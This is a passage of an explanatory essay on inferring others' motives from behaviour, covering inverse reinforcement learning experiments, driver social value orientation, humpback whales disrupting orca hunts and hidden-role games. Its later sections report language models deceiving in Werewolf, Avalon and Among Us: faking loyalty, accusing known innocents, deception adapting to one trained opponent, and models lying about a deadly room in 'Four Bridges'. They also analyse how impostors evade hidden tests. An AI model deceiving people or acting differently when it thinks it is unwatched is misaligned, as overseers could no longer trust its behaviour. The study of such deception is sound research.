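| Two-step, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 | 6 |
| Two-step, best-policy gap | 0.392 | 1.431 | 11 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 | 103 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 | 5 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 | 49 |

For the two-step method with the stability gap, splitting the same number of records between four groups instead of one cut the squared error to about a fifteenth. If random guessing means picking a λ anywhere between −5 and 5, the typical error was about 2.4 with one group and 0.6 with four. An error of 0.6 is small on that scale, but too large to distinguish a G with a λ of 0.25 from an indifferent one.

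The direct method did almost as well with one group as with four. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only what can be inferred from the records alone. The methods also use priors, which may have favoured the right answer among those that fitted the records. In games with four players the direct method was less reliable, and it got worse as the number of records grew.

All the simulated agents followed the choice formula, as both methods assume, and Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that their gaps may not capture human irrationality. They also found that estimates were poor when agents behaved almost at random or almost perfectly. An agent that always takes its best option shows which option it prefers but not how strongly, and an observer needs to know how strongly to work out λ.

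### A kitchen with spiteful cooks

A second experiment used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players prepare food together. Three simulated cooks worked in pairs. One got a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. Each had a λ between −0.25 and 0, so most of them slightly preferred their partner to fail. A cook could pass a tomato across the table or block the pot.

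The algorithms received 1,000 records, either all from one pair or spread over the three possible pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one cook with an AI partner. The AI pursued the replaced cook's estimated reward plus λ times the remaining cook's estimated reward. The researchers set λ between −8 and 8. The remaining cook now pursued only its own true reward, without spite. The researchers compared how well this cook did beside the AI and beside an ideal partner that knew the true rewards.

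With records from all three pairs, the two-step method had an error of 0.025 on this measure. With records from one pair, its error was 0.330, and MAMQL's was 0.450. An AI that copied the replaced cook had an error of 0.548. Although the AI trained on all three pairs had seen only mildly hostile cooks, it behaved almost exactly like the ideal partner at every setting of λ, including the kindest.

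The AI based on MAMQL did not become more helpful as its λ rose, and its partner sometimes did worse. To see how this can happen, suppose that each delivery is worth 1 to the first cook and 0.1 to the second, and that the second has a λ of −0.25 towards the first. Each delivery is then worth 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 to the second cook overall, so it obstructs deliveries. A program that mistakes this spite for a dislike of deliveries will treat −0.15 as the second cook's own reward. If an AI with its λ set to 8 now replaces the first cook, it values each delivery at 1 − 8 × 0.15 = −0.2 and stops delivering, so the second cook loses the 0.1 it would have gained from each one. With its λ set to 0, the AI would have kept delivering, so the harm came from setting it to care about its partner.

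A robot trying to help C could make the same mistake. If C refuses food because it resents the person offering it, the robot might conclude that C is not hungry.

This kitchen had 3,420 possible situations and was the largest that would fit in the graphics processor's memory. The method also requires a model of how each action changes the situation, which is easy to supply for a game but not for a real street.

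### Selfish and considerate drivers

Researchers had already tried to estimate concern for others from recordings of real people. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, did this for drivers, so that a self-driving car could predict who would let it in. They used social value orientation, a psychological measure that expresses concern for others as an angle φ (unrelated to the φ above):

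utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

At 0° a driver cares only about its own reward, at 45° it weighs both rewards equally, at 90° it cares only about the other's reward, and at −45° it tries to maximize its own reward minus the other's. For angles between −90° and 90°, dividing the formula by cos φ gives the earlier formula with λ = tan φ.

The researchers learned what drivers value from recordings of a Californian highway in the public NGSIM dataset. They then predicted each car's path for a range of angles, assuming that the drivers were responding to each other as well as they could. For each driver, they chose the angle whose predicted path came closest to the real one.

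They tested the predictions on 92 merges and measured error relative to a model that treated other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. The relative error was 0.947 for a model in which drivers responded to each other but were all selfish, 0.821 with the best fixed angle for each interaction, and 0.753 when the program kept updating the angle. Later papers cite this last result as a 25% improvement, but the improvement over the model of selfish drivers was about 20%.

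The angle helped with prediction, but it may not have measured concern for others. In one merge, the program rated the car in the target lane as selfish at two seconds, as more considerate at five seconds when it dropped back, and as selfish again once the other car had merged. Psychologists regard social value orientation as fairly stable, so a change within seconds suggests that the angle described the driver's behaviour at that moment. In a simulated merge where the researchers knew the true angle, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars were strongly affecting each other. Similarly, G's λ can't be inferred when G's actions don't affect anyone else.

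A merge also shows a driver with one partner for a short time, which is the case that Villin and Dimitrakakis found ambiguous. A driver who leaves a large gap may be considerate or may just like large gaps. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, point out that road recordings don't show how drivers use the controls, and that researchers can't set the cars' starting positions and speeds. A difference in circumstances could therefore look like a difference in character. For example, Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, but this may be because merging drivers are running out of lane.

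Later studies of driving have kept social value orientation but questioned what the angle means. Tong, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, found that social value orientation characterised encounters at junctions without traffic lights better than speed and similar measures. Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, estimated a similar preference from left turns across traffic and concluded that drivers may make competitive moves to coordinate. A driver who pushes forward can settle who goes first, which may save time for both.

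Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *SocialDriveGen* that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a lot about their own welfare, from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's. They add that drivers can't know where strangers are trying to go. In their formula, a driver's concern for another covers only the other's safety, comfort and normal driving, and a separate weight sets how much these matter compared with the driver's own goal. They used the formula to generate simulated traffic, so it is unclear whether it would measure real drivers' concern any better.

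*SocialTraj* (2025) shows how far an estimate can go wrong. Its program analysed a merge where the car in the target lane drove slowly, at about 7 metres per second at first, while a faster car moved in ahead of it. The program's estimate for the slow driver rose quickly to about 135°, which the paper interprets as strong altruism. In Schwarting and colleagues' formula, an angle of 135° gives the driver's own reward a negative weight, so the driver would prefer to be worse off. Slow traffic ahead would be a simpler explanation for the low speed.

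Psychologists usually measure social value orientation with questionnaires instead. Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026), in *Social values behind the wheel*, measured it this way among drivers in the West Midlands, Athens and Valencia, and asked them how likely they were to speed in various scenes. In the West Midlands, risky driving habits were less strongly linked to speeding among drivers who cared more about others. In Athens, concern for others mainly strengthened the link between a tendency to speed and the stated likelihood of speeding, and in Valencia the evidence was patchier. If the same trait goes with different driving in different places, a robot that learned to infer it in one place may misjudge drivers in another.

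### Waiting for the company to change

Villin and Dimitrakakis write that an observer can't freely choose agents to meet their condition, and that the condition is hard to check in practice. They suggest using whatever groups are available, since more groups generally reduce the ambiguity. A hospital robot may see the same nurse with many colleagues in a month, while a household robot may see the same two people together for years. Since people choose their friends, any newcomers a household robot meets may be much like the people it already knows, and G would then treat both alike whatever its motives were.

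The robot can prepare by recording who was present each time it observed G, because averaging G's behaviour over all companions would discard the differences that reveal λ. It can also record what each companion stood to gain or lose, so that it gives more weight to a visit from someone who likes dogs than to another visit from someone who fears them.

When a newcomer such as D arrives, the robot should give visits in the first few days little weight until D has shown that it likes dogs and G has had a chance to notice. The theorem assumes that agents know what their partners want, and G may not know that D likes dogs. If a caring G supposes that D is as frightened as C, it will block the dog 73% of the time, exactly as often as a G that only likes the shade.

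## Humpback whales that interrupt killer whale attacks

An animal can protect another by getting in an attacker's way, even if it is there for its own reasons. Biologists face this ambiguity with humpback whales, which sometimes swim into a killer whale hunt and get between the hunters and a seal or sea lion. Discover's *Humpback Whales Play Hero and Protect Smaller Marine Mammals From Orcas* describes a research team that watched ten killer whales around two agitated humpbacks. The team first thought the killer whales were checking whether either humpback was weak, and only saw the seal between the humpbacks when it watched the video.

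Robert Pitman, a marine ecologist on that ship, later gathered similar accounts. In *Humpback whales interfering when mammal-eating killer whales attack other species* (2016), Pitman, Deecke and colleagues describe 115 encounters between the two species from 1951 to 2012. Some killer whale populations eat mammals and others eat fish, and 95% of the groups that could be identified were mammal-eaters. In the 72 encounters where observers saw which species approached the other, humpbacks approached in 41 and killer whales in 31. Killer whales that approached humpbacks seemed to be looking for calves or juveniles to attack. Of the 38 groups of mammal-eaters that humpbacks approached, more than four in five were already attacking or eating prey.

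The victim was another humpback in only 6 of the 56 attacks in which humpbacks became involved. It was a sea lion in 27, a gray whale in 5 and an ocean sunfish in 2. In at least 31 of the 56, the humpbacks mobbed the killer whales, harassing them by charging, bellowing or slashing with their tails and flippers.

The longest encounter was in Monterey Bay, California, in May 2012, after killer whales had attacked a gray whale and her calf. Bittel (2016), in *Why Humpback Whales Protect Other Animals From Killer Whales*, reports that two humpbacks were there during the attack and about 14 more arrived after the calf died. One humpback stayed within a body length of the carcass, facing it, and slashed its tail whenever a killer whale came to feed. The humpbacks kept this up for six and a half hours, with thick swarms of krill, a favourite food, nearby.

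An adult humpback that interrupts a killer whale attack is in much the same position as the armoured guard in the earlier example, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of devotion than it appears. Pitman and colleagues found no report of killer whales killing or seriously wounding an adult humpback, and lone humpbacks sometimes approached groups of ten or more killer whales. The humpbacks mostly gave up time and food, so even if they were acting for the victim's sake, their behaviour would show only a modest λ towards it.

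### What the records leave out

The humpbacks often failed to save the victim. Observers recorded the fate of the prey in 44 encounters where killer whales were attacking another species, and the killer whales killed it in 36 of them. At least five of the seals and sea lions were probably dead before the humpbacks arrived. Pitman and colleagues give no success rate for hunts without humpbacks, so we can't tell from these figures whether the humpbacks made escape more likely.

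The accounts came from at least 54 observers, including researchers, naturalists and passengers on whale-watching boats. Pitman and colleagues warn that these reports vary widely in accuracy and interpretation. People are also more likely to record a dramatic clash than a humpback that keeps feeding during a hunt. Even if most humpbacks swam away when they heard killer whales, the reports would mainly describe those that intervened. The accounts therefore show that humpbacks interfere with hunts in many parts of the world, but not how often humpbacks that hear a hunt do so.

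Pitman and four of his co-authors disagreed about what the humpbacks were trying to do in footage of one attack on a sea lion. Pitman concluded that the humpbacks struck out only when killer whales passed close by, while the other four thought the humpbacks were trying to hit the sea lion.

### Four explanations and their predictions

The humpbacks may be concerned for the victim. Lori Marino, an expert on whale and dolphin intelligence whom Bittel interviewed, argues that humpbacks are intelligent enough to respond with empathy. If she is right, concern is a possible motive, but we would still have to check whether it fits the details of the behaviour better than other explanations do.

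Alternatively, humpbacks may have evolved to defend their relatives, and other species may benefit by accident, an effect biologists call spillover. Calves tend to return to their mothers' feeding grounds, so neighbouring humpbacks are more closely related to each other than humpbacks in general. A humpback that rushes to every attack will sometimes save a relative.

Such a habit can evolve even if it usually benefits other species. According to Hamilton's rule, helping relatives can spread when relatedness × benefit is greater than cost, with benefit and cost measured in offspring. If only 11% of hunts involve a humpback, the condition becomes

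0.11 × relatedness × benefit > cost

If the helper and the victim had a relatedness of 0.05, an illustrative value, the benefit to the victim would have to be about 180 times the cost to the helper. That is conceivable if the helper loses an hour's feeding and a calf would otherwise die. But *Tending the sick*, a study of humpbacks that stay with entangled companions, notes that two random adults are barely related. At a relatedness of 0.005, the benefit would have to be about 1,800 times the cost, and more if the helper often arrives too late.

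A third possibility is that individual humpbacks learn to react aggressively to the calls of hunting killer whales. Alisa Schulman-Janiger, one of Pitman's co-authors, told Bittel that not all humpbacks interfere and that many of those that interfere have scars from earlier killer whale attacks, perhaps from when they were calves.

Finally, humpbacks may gain from harassing killer whales no matter what species the killer whales are hunting. Mobbing can drive a predator out of an area, which would make the area safer for the humpbacks' own young. Elephants similarly mob lions, which can kill an elephant calf but seldom threaten an adult.

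| Explanation | Do they come before they can know the victim? | What do they do if it is a sea lion? | What do they do once it is dead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the victim | Yes, if they care about any victim | Help it | Leave |
| Defence of kin | Yes | Leave, unless the response is hard to switch off | Leave |
| Learned response to calls | Yes | Stay while the calls last | Stay while the calls last |
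| Gain from harassment | Yes | Harass the killer whales | Harass the killer whales |

### Comparing the predictions with the records

The humpbacks probably set out without knowing which animal was under attack. Mammal-eating killer whales hunt almost silently, because their prey can hear them, and often start calling once an attack has begun. Some humpbacks came from more than a kilometre away, too far to see the victim, and in two encounters underwater microphones picked up the killer whales' calls before the humpbacks arrived. All four explanations are consistent with this, so the long approach does little to show which is right. But it does mean that a humpback heading for a seal hunt isn't necessarily trying to help a seal.

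What humpbacks do on arrival is better evidence. The newcomers always acted aggressively towards the killer whales when the victim was another humpback, but when it was another species, some left, some watched from the edge and some attacked. The victim's species therefore seems to matter, as defence of kin predicts, though the comparison rests on only a few attacks on humpbacks. Defence of kin doesn't explain why some humpbacks went on fighting over a sea lion, since a whale that came only for its relatives could have left.

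Humpbacks also arrived or stayed after the victim had died, which is evidence against concern for the victim. In one encounter, a humpback arrived after killer whales had killed an elephant seal, then chased the killer whales. In two others, groups of up to seven humpbacks joined killer whales that had made a kill, and some or all of the humpbacks followed them. The whale guarding the gray whale calf stayed with the carcass. It may have been treating the calf as if it were still alive, or keeping the killer whales from eating it. In five encounters observers saw no prey, and in four of these the humpbacks followed or chased the killer whales. Prey may have been out of sight, but these cases fit an interest in the killer whales better than an interest in a victim.

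Defence of relatives is probably the best explanation for why humpbacks respond to hunts at all, and some benefit from harassing killer whales would explain why they persist. Learning could account for the differences between individuals. Observers photographed one male at two attacks on sea lions in the same Alaskan strait, 15 years apart. This suggests a lasting habit, though a whale that returns to the same strait every year will come across many hunts.

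An evolutionary explanation of this behaviour does not show what a whale wants. Natural selection may have favoured rushing to an attack because this sometimes saved relatives, and it may have done so by making humpbacks feel concern for any animal under attack. Similarly, parents love their children for the children's sake, even though that love evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes. Evidence about a humpback's aim has to come from how it adjusts its behaviour to the victim and the killer whales.

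### Calls without a hunt

Humpbacks do not always come to fight when they hear killer whales hunting. In *Predator sound playbacks reveal strong avoidance responses in a fight strategist baleen whale*, Curé, Sivle and colleagues (2015) played recordings to eight humpbacks off Spitsbergen in summer. From a boat about 800 metres away, they played 15 minutes of calls from mammal-eating killer whales that were attacking and eating prey. The humpbacks stopped feeding and moved quickly away.

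Benti, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Indication that the behavioural responses of humpback whales to killer whale sounds*, combined these results with ten playbacks in Norwegian fjords in winter. The calls of mammal-eaters drove off seven of the eight summer whales, but in winter two whales approached and two moved away. Recordings of herring-eating killer whales attracted humpbacks in five of six trials, probably because the calls led them to food. The overall difference between the three conditions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.075), but became so (p = 0.018) when the researchers left out one whale whose deep dive before the playback had distorted its score.

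These experiments are evidence against the idea that every humpback automatically fights when it hears a hunt, but they may not apply to Monterey Bay. Pitman and colleagues had no reports of humpbacks approaching mammal-eating killer whales in the north-east Atlantic. The recordings came from Alaskan killer whales that the Norwegian humpbacks had probably never heard, and the summer whales had been exposed to naval sonar shortly before, which may have made them more nervous. A learned response would explain why humpbacks differ between regions. Playing the same calls in Monterey Bay, with no prey in the water, would test more directly whether the calls attract humpbacks there.

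Later observations support the original accounts. *Foraging behaviour and ecology of transient killer whales within a deep submarine canyon system* (2024) reports 11 encounters with humpbacks, mostly while the killer whales were hunting or eating other mammals. The humpbacks approached aggressively, and some placed themselves between the killer whales and sea lions. A 2025 review, *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales*, still calls the motives puzzling. It suggests that humpbacks may have a culture of harassing predators or a general protective response to signs of distress. Pitman and colleagues think humpbacks are unlikely to respond to calls from prey of other species.

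In Norway, humpbacks join killer whales to feed. *Escalating competition in changing seas* describes how killer whales have increasingly harassed humpbacks since 2016, probably because the humpbacks keep taking herring that the killer whales have herded. The humpbacks often lift their tails and flippers out of the water, away from the attackers. An observer who had read only about Monterey Bay could easily think they were defending an unseen victim.

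### An act's effect and its aim

An act's effect can differ from its aim. If a humpback drives killer whales away from a seal, the seal benefits whether the humpback was trying to save it, trying to get rid of the killer whales or responding to their calls. Protection can therefore be a by-product of a general rule that has nothing to do with the protected animal. Humpbacks clearly do not save every seal, but protection could be a by-product even if they did.

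A robot that recorded only whether the prey survived could draw two opposite conclusions, neither of them justified. If it saw mostly escapes, it would conclude that humpbacks value seals. If it saw all 44 known outcomes, it might conclude that humpbacks help killer whales hunt, since the prey died in 36. Suppose that a humpback that cares about seals and one that only harasses killer whales disrupt a hunt equally, so that a seal escapes three times in ten with either. The likelihood ratio for the two motives is then 1, and the robot would learn nothing about the motive however many hunts it recorded.

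Watching what the humpback does after the seal dies would correct the mistake. Suppose a humpback that cares about the seal keeps harassing the killer whales 20% of the time, and one that only wants to drive them off does so 60% of the time. If the two motives were equally probable at first, seeing the harassment continue once would lower the probability of concern to 25%, and seeing it a second time would lower it to 10%. But this works only if the humpback can tell that the seal is dead. If a caring humpback often can't, and so continues 50% of the time, the first observation would lower the probability only to about 45%.

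The robot can learn more when the killer whales leave and the seal is still alive, because the humpback can then follow the killer whales or stay with the seal. As in the moved-threat test, this would help the robot learn whether the humpback's movements depend on the seal or on the killer whales. The robot should also check whether the humpback or the seal moved. In one Antarctic encounter, a Weddell seal may have sought refuge among the humpbacks, which would have put them between it and the killer whales without any of them trying to shield it.

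The distinction changes what the robot should expect next. The rule that an enemy's enemy tends to be a friend suggests that a humpback and a seal are on the same side, so the humpback would also protect the seal from a shark. A humpback that only wants to drive off killer whales has no reason to do so. The biologist Nan Hauser believes that a humpback protected a diver from a shark in the Cook Islands in 2017, which killer whale calls could not explain. But *Whale Allegedly Protects Diver From Shark, But Questions Remain* (Gibbens, 2018) reports that other scientists were sceptical, and one disputed case can't show a general concern for others.

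A humpback can therefore save a seal without valuing it or being willing to side with it against any other threat. The humpback's reason for driving off the attackers does not affect whether the seal is a moral patient, because it does not affect the seal's capacity to suffer. The seal also cannot count on being protected again. Pitman and colleagues suggest that killer whales might keep humpbacks from interfering by falling silent when the humpbacks approach. The seal would then lose its protection even though its relationship with the humpback had not changed.

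## Hidden-role games, where an enemy can act as a protector

An enemy may protect someone in order to seem to care about them. People, and programs that deal with people, can gain a lot from this belief, whereas a humpback whale gains nothing if a bystander believes it cares about seals. Hidden-role games make such pretence part of a contest with fixed rules. A few players know who the enemies are, usually because they are the enemies, and the rest must work it out from votes, accusations and defences. Researchers can check whether a player trusted the right people because the true roles are on record.

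In the five-player version of *The Resistance: Avalon*, three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. The Spies know each other, and one Resistance player, Merlin, knows everyone's role. In each round a player proposes two or three people for a mission, and all five vote openly on the proposal. The chosen players then secretly play success or failure. Resistance players must play success, Spies may play either, and a single failure makes the mission fail. Everyone learns how many failures there were but not who played them. The Spies win after three failed missions or five rejected proposals in a row. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, unless the Assassin, who is one of the Spies, then correctly guesses who Merlin is.

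Werewolf, also called Mafia, relies more on talk. In a common eight-player version, two werewolves secretly choose a victim each night, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor picks one player to protect. By day the survivors argue and vote to exile someone. The villagers win by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

### Sixty ways to deal the roles

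Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, describe DeepRole, an early program that played Avalon well. It considers every way the roles could have fallen. There are 10 possible pairs of Spies, 3 Resistance players who could be Merlin and 2 Spies who could be the Assassin, which makes 60 assignments. All 60 start out equally probable, and DeepRole updates them after each public event:

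probability of an assignment ∝ prior × consistency × chance of the observed moves

Consistency is 0 if the events rule out the assignment and 1 otherwise. The last term is the product of each player's chance of acting as it did, given its role in that assignment.

Suppose players 1 and 2 go on a mission and one failure is played. At least one of them must be a Spy, which rules out 3 of the 10 possible pairs of Spies and leaves 42 role assignments. If those 42 are equally probable, the chance that player 1 is a Spy rises from 40% to 57%, and the chance for each player who stayed behind falls to 29%. Multiplying the players' chances one by one would miss this, because a Resistance player always plays success and each of the two, considered separately, could have done so.

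A Spy can play success to look loyal, much as an enemy can protect someone for show. A successful mission would prove both players loyal only if Spies always sabotaged. If each Spy plays success 80% of the time, a successful mission lowers the chance that player 1 is a Spy from 40% to only 36%.

DeepRole uses its own strategy to estimate how likely each move is. It computes that strategy by counterfactual regret minimisation, playing a situation out against itself many times and shifting towards the moves that would have done better. Avalon is too large to play through to the end this way, so 45 neural networks, one for each combination of mission score and proposal number, estimate the Resistance's chance of winning under every assignment of roles.

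Serrino and colleagues then let DeepRole play on a popular Avalon website. Playing with four humans, it won 60.0% of 80 games, whereas a human in the same seat won 48.1%, a difference of about two standard errors. DeepRole won more often than humans both as Resistance (51.4% against 40.3%) and as a Spy (67.4% against 59.7%), but with about 40 games on each side, neither difference is reliable. The human players could chat, but DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages, so it had to infer its allies only from what they did, as a robot watching G and C would. Later work also uses what players say. *CSP4SDG* (2025) treats public events as hard constraints on who can hold which role, and players' claims as soft constraints.

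### Finding an enemy and playing one

Language models play hidden-role games by talking, and the rules strongly affect who wins. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), the werewolves won 70 of 100 games of Werewolf, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. By contrast, in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), where Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats, the villagers won 73.4% of 500 games under standard rules.

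The researchers attribute this to one strategy, in which the Seer reveals itself at once and the Doctor protects it every night. They changed the rules until the villagers' win rate fell to 56.7%. But most of the drop came while the Doctor could still protect the same player every night, when they changed the speaking order and stopped exiling a player at random after a tied vote. Banning repeated protection and rotating the speaking order lowered the win rate by only another four points, which is within the margin of error.

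He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, compared the two skills by having ten models play both sides of six hidden-role games. As villagers in Werewolf, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast 77% and 76% of their votes for a real werewolf, compared with 43% for random voting. The four smallest models did not reliably beat chance. In The Resistance, the game on which Avalon is based, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of the ten as a Resistance player (1296) and Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest (603), but both had middling ratings as Spies (1076 and 1050). The ratings depend on which models are competing, and GPT-5-mini came last of eight models in Game Arena's Werewolf tournament.

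These results count against Agarwal and colleagues' hypothesis that models are generally better at deceiving than at detecting deception. In their study, listeners were 52% accurate at judging whether a statement was deceptive. But the study scored listeners against the speakers' own reports, and villagers labelled 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive. A listener who trusted an honest villager could therefore be marked wrong.

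Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, cut Mafia down to a single decision. A detective knows who the mafioso is, the mafioso claims to be innocent, and a villager must choose whom to believe. They model the mafia's chance of winning, p, as

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m measures how well the mafioso deceives, d how well the detective gets the truth across, and v how strongly the villager responds to the difference. Over 14,000 games with ten models, the best villager, Grok 3 Mini, voted correctly 85.7% of the time, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4, 50.6%, which is no better than a coin toss. A more responsive villager is not always safer, though. If m exceeds d by 1, the mafia wins 73% of games when v is 1 and 88% when v is 2, because the villager follows whoever is more convincing.

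Training can improve both skills, but not equally. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three hidden-role games. It first imitated winning players and then learned from its own wins and losses, always against Gemma-3-27B. The table gives its win rates (%) in those three games and three others.

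| Side | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After learning from wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the enemy | Gemma-3-27B | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Finding the enemy | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 |
| Playing the enemy | Gemma-3-27B | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 |
| Playing the enemy | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Learning from wins helped the model find enemies, whoever was playing them. It also made the model much better at playing the enemy, but only against the opponent it had trained with, which suggests that its deception had adapted to that opponent.

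### Defending an innocent player

A werewolf can win trust by defending a villager. It knows who the villagers are, so it can argue for an accused player who is innocent and wait until their death reveals their role. The defence then looks like good judgement. An observer could correctly infer that the werewolf wanted to save the villager from exile and still be wrong to think they were on the same side.

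Villagers have to guess whom to defend, so a perfect record is suspicious. Suppose a villager's defences are right 60% of the time, and a werewolf defends equally often but only ever defends innocent players. A villager would be right three times running with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, while the werewolf would be right every time. If two of the seven players other than the observer are werewolves, three correct defences raise the probability that the defender is a werewolf from 29% to 65%. A Seer who had inspected the accused players would also have a perfect record.

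Experienced players are wary of conspicuous loyalty. The SC2Mafia Wiki glossary *Forum Mafia Terminology* defines "chainsawing" as defending someone by attacking their accuser. It warns villagers against siding strongly with anyone whose role they cannot confirm, and treats two players who chainsaw for each other as especially questionable.

Researchers have measured accusations much more closely than defences. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, tested 40 versions of openly available models on 1,224 messages from Werewolf games in which one player voiced suspicion of another. The models rated players from −3 (surely a villager) to 3 (surely a werewolf). When a werewolf made a direct accusation, suspicion of the target rose by 0.74 on average, and suspicion of the werewolf fell by 0.34. If the model already trusted the accuser, suspicion of the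 target rose by about the same amount whether the accuser was a werewolf (0.96) or a villager (0.94).

A werewolf that has earned trust by defending one villager can therefore use that trust to accuse another. Larger models resisted accusations from werewolves they already distrusted, but not from those they trusted. The tests included no model with more than 120 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues leave defence to future work.

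SocialGym indirectly tests whether defending a player is a useful cue to someone's side. GPT-5-mini wrote itself a playbook that recommended voting for a player "to see who defends them". When villagers followed the playbook, the share of their votes cast against werewolves fell from 68% to 48%, and their win rate fell from 63% to 40%. Werewolves who followed it also did worse, winning 18% of games instead of 37%. They called for such votes on the first day in 95% of games, and the villagers then cast 82% of their votes against the werewolves. The playbook contained other advice, so the result does not isolate the effect of this tactic, but it does not support inferring players' sides from who defends whom.

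An impostor may not need to fake a rescue to avoid suspicion. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models play a three-dimensional version of Among Us, in which two impostors try to kill six crewmates without giving themselves away. Camouflage, such as pretending to do chores or wandering about with the others, was the tactic that best separated winning models from losing ones. None of the 23 deceptive tactics they catalogued was a faked rescue.

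### When a rescue is a costly signal

An enemy can say "I'm on your side" or give a warning as easily as a friend can, which is why economists call such statements "cheap talk". In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent in a group knows that a certain room is deadly. That agent deceived the others in 6% of runs when it was GPT-5.6 Terra and in 100% when it was Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.6. Some listeners also doubted honest warnings.

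Shielding someone can be better evidence if it is a costly signal, meaning that an agent of the wrong kind would not gain overall by doing it. Suppose a true ally loses 2 in effort and risk by shielding C. An impostor loses the same 2, plus another 4 because it wants C gone, for a total of 6. These figures and the others in the rest of this section are illustrative.

If the observer's trust is worth 5 to either of them, the ally gains 3 by shielding and the impostor loses 1, so only the ally shields. If trust is worth 10, the ally gains 8 and the impostor gains 4, so both shield and the act tells the observer nothing. The signal works only when

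cost to an ally < value of trust < cost to an impostor

Observers can use the size of a sacrifice to estimate how much an honest helper cares, but not to tell whether a helper in a hidden-role game is honest. If an honest helper and a disguised enemy each lost 6 points by shielding someone, neither would do it for trust worth 5 points and both would do it for trust worth 10.

Agents also make mistakes. The table applies the choice formula with β = 1 to an agent that is equally likely to be an ally or an impostor.

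| Value of trust | Chance an ally shields | Chance an impostor shields | Probability of an ally after a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 27% | 78% |
| 10 | over 99% | 98% | 50% |

When trust is worth 5, failing to shield C is even more informative than shielding it, and lowers the probability that the player is an ally to 6%.

The robot can partly control how valuable its trust is, because that depends on what it lets a trusted agent do. An impostor may not bother with a rescue that only earns G a place in the group's discussions, but will carry one out if it earns G the door codes.

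### Cues that stop working once known

A cue can lose its value because an observer relies on it. Suppose the robot has watched many rescues while its trust was worth 5 and has learned that 78% of rescuers are allies. It then starts giving every rescuer the door codes, which are worth 10. Impostors begin to shield too, and the actual share of allies among rescuers drops to 50%, but the robot still estimates 78% from its earlier records.

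An agent can adapt quickly to an observer. He and colleagues rewarded hidden players only for winning, yet the share of the players' speeches that nearly copied an opponent's earlier speech rose from 2% to 45% partway through training, apparently to help them blend in. It fell back to 3% with further training. The hidden players also stated fewer outright falsehoods and more often accused players they knew to be innocent (in 34% of speeches, up from 22% before they began learning from wins). Other players can check a false claim about the game against the record, but an accusation is harder to refute.

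Agents can fake guilt as well as loyalty. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester to the game, a character that traditionally wins by getting itself exiled, so it has a reason to look suspicious. The Jester won more often than either other side in four of six conditions, and the werewolves never won more than 20% of games in any condition. These figures are rough because each condition had only ten games. A Jester can easily exploit an observer who treats suspicious behaviour as a sign of a werewolf.

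The robot can respond by trusting rescuers only some of the time. If it trusts a rescuer with probability q and its trust is worth 10 to the rescuer, an impostor expects to gain 10q − 6 from a rescue, so it stops shielding once q is below 0.6. A true ally expects to gain 10q − 2, so it keeps shielding as long as q is above 0.2. But the robot then turns away more than four in ten real allies. The policy is also hard to maintain, because once only allies shield, the robot does better by trusting every rescuer, which would bring the impostors back.

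### Repeated rescues, hidden tests and several observers

The robot could instead ask for more than one rescue. If trust is worth 10 and requires two rescues, an impostor would lose 12 and so gives up, while an ally would lose only 4. With n rescues, the signal works when the value of trust is between 2n and 6n. Avalon's rules set a similar limit on faking. A Spy can play success to look loyal, but a third successful mission ends the game in the Resistance's favour unless the Assassin finds Merlin, so the Spies can usually help only twice without risking defeat.

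Repeated protection helps the robot identify an impostor only if protecting that particular player hurts the impostor. A werewolf that defends one villager can kill another that night, so the defence may hurt it no more than it would hurt an ally, and further defences would not expose it. The robot learns more from a rescue when the protected player is someone the enemy badly wants to remove, such as a Seer who has announced its role.

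An impostor also has no reason to shield C if it believes that nobody will know. If it thinks the probability of being watched is w, and trust is worth 10, it shields C when 10w is more than 6. A hidden test therefore works only if the impostor thinks the chance of being watched is below 60%, and an agent that knows the robot runs hidden tests may never think the chance is that low. An ally who shields C only to gain the robot's trust would also stop if it thought the chance was below 20%. If G rescues C while believing that nobody will see, that is therefore evidence that G cares about C.

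True protectors get no credit for protection that nobody sees. In Werewolf, the Doctor acts at night, and the other players may never learn whom it protected. In Agarwal and colleagues' games, Doctors drew more suspicion on average (60.8%) than werewolves did (53.3%), and suspicion was higher after a failed protection (62.1%) than after a successful one (54.3%). This breakdown covers only 324 statements, about ten games' worth, and Doctors made 39 of them, so the ranking could be due to chance.

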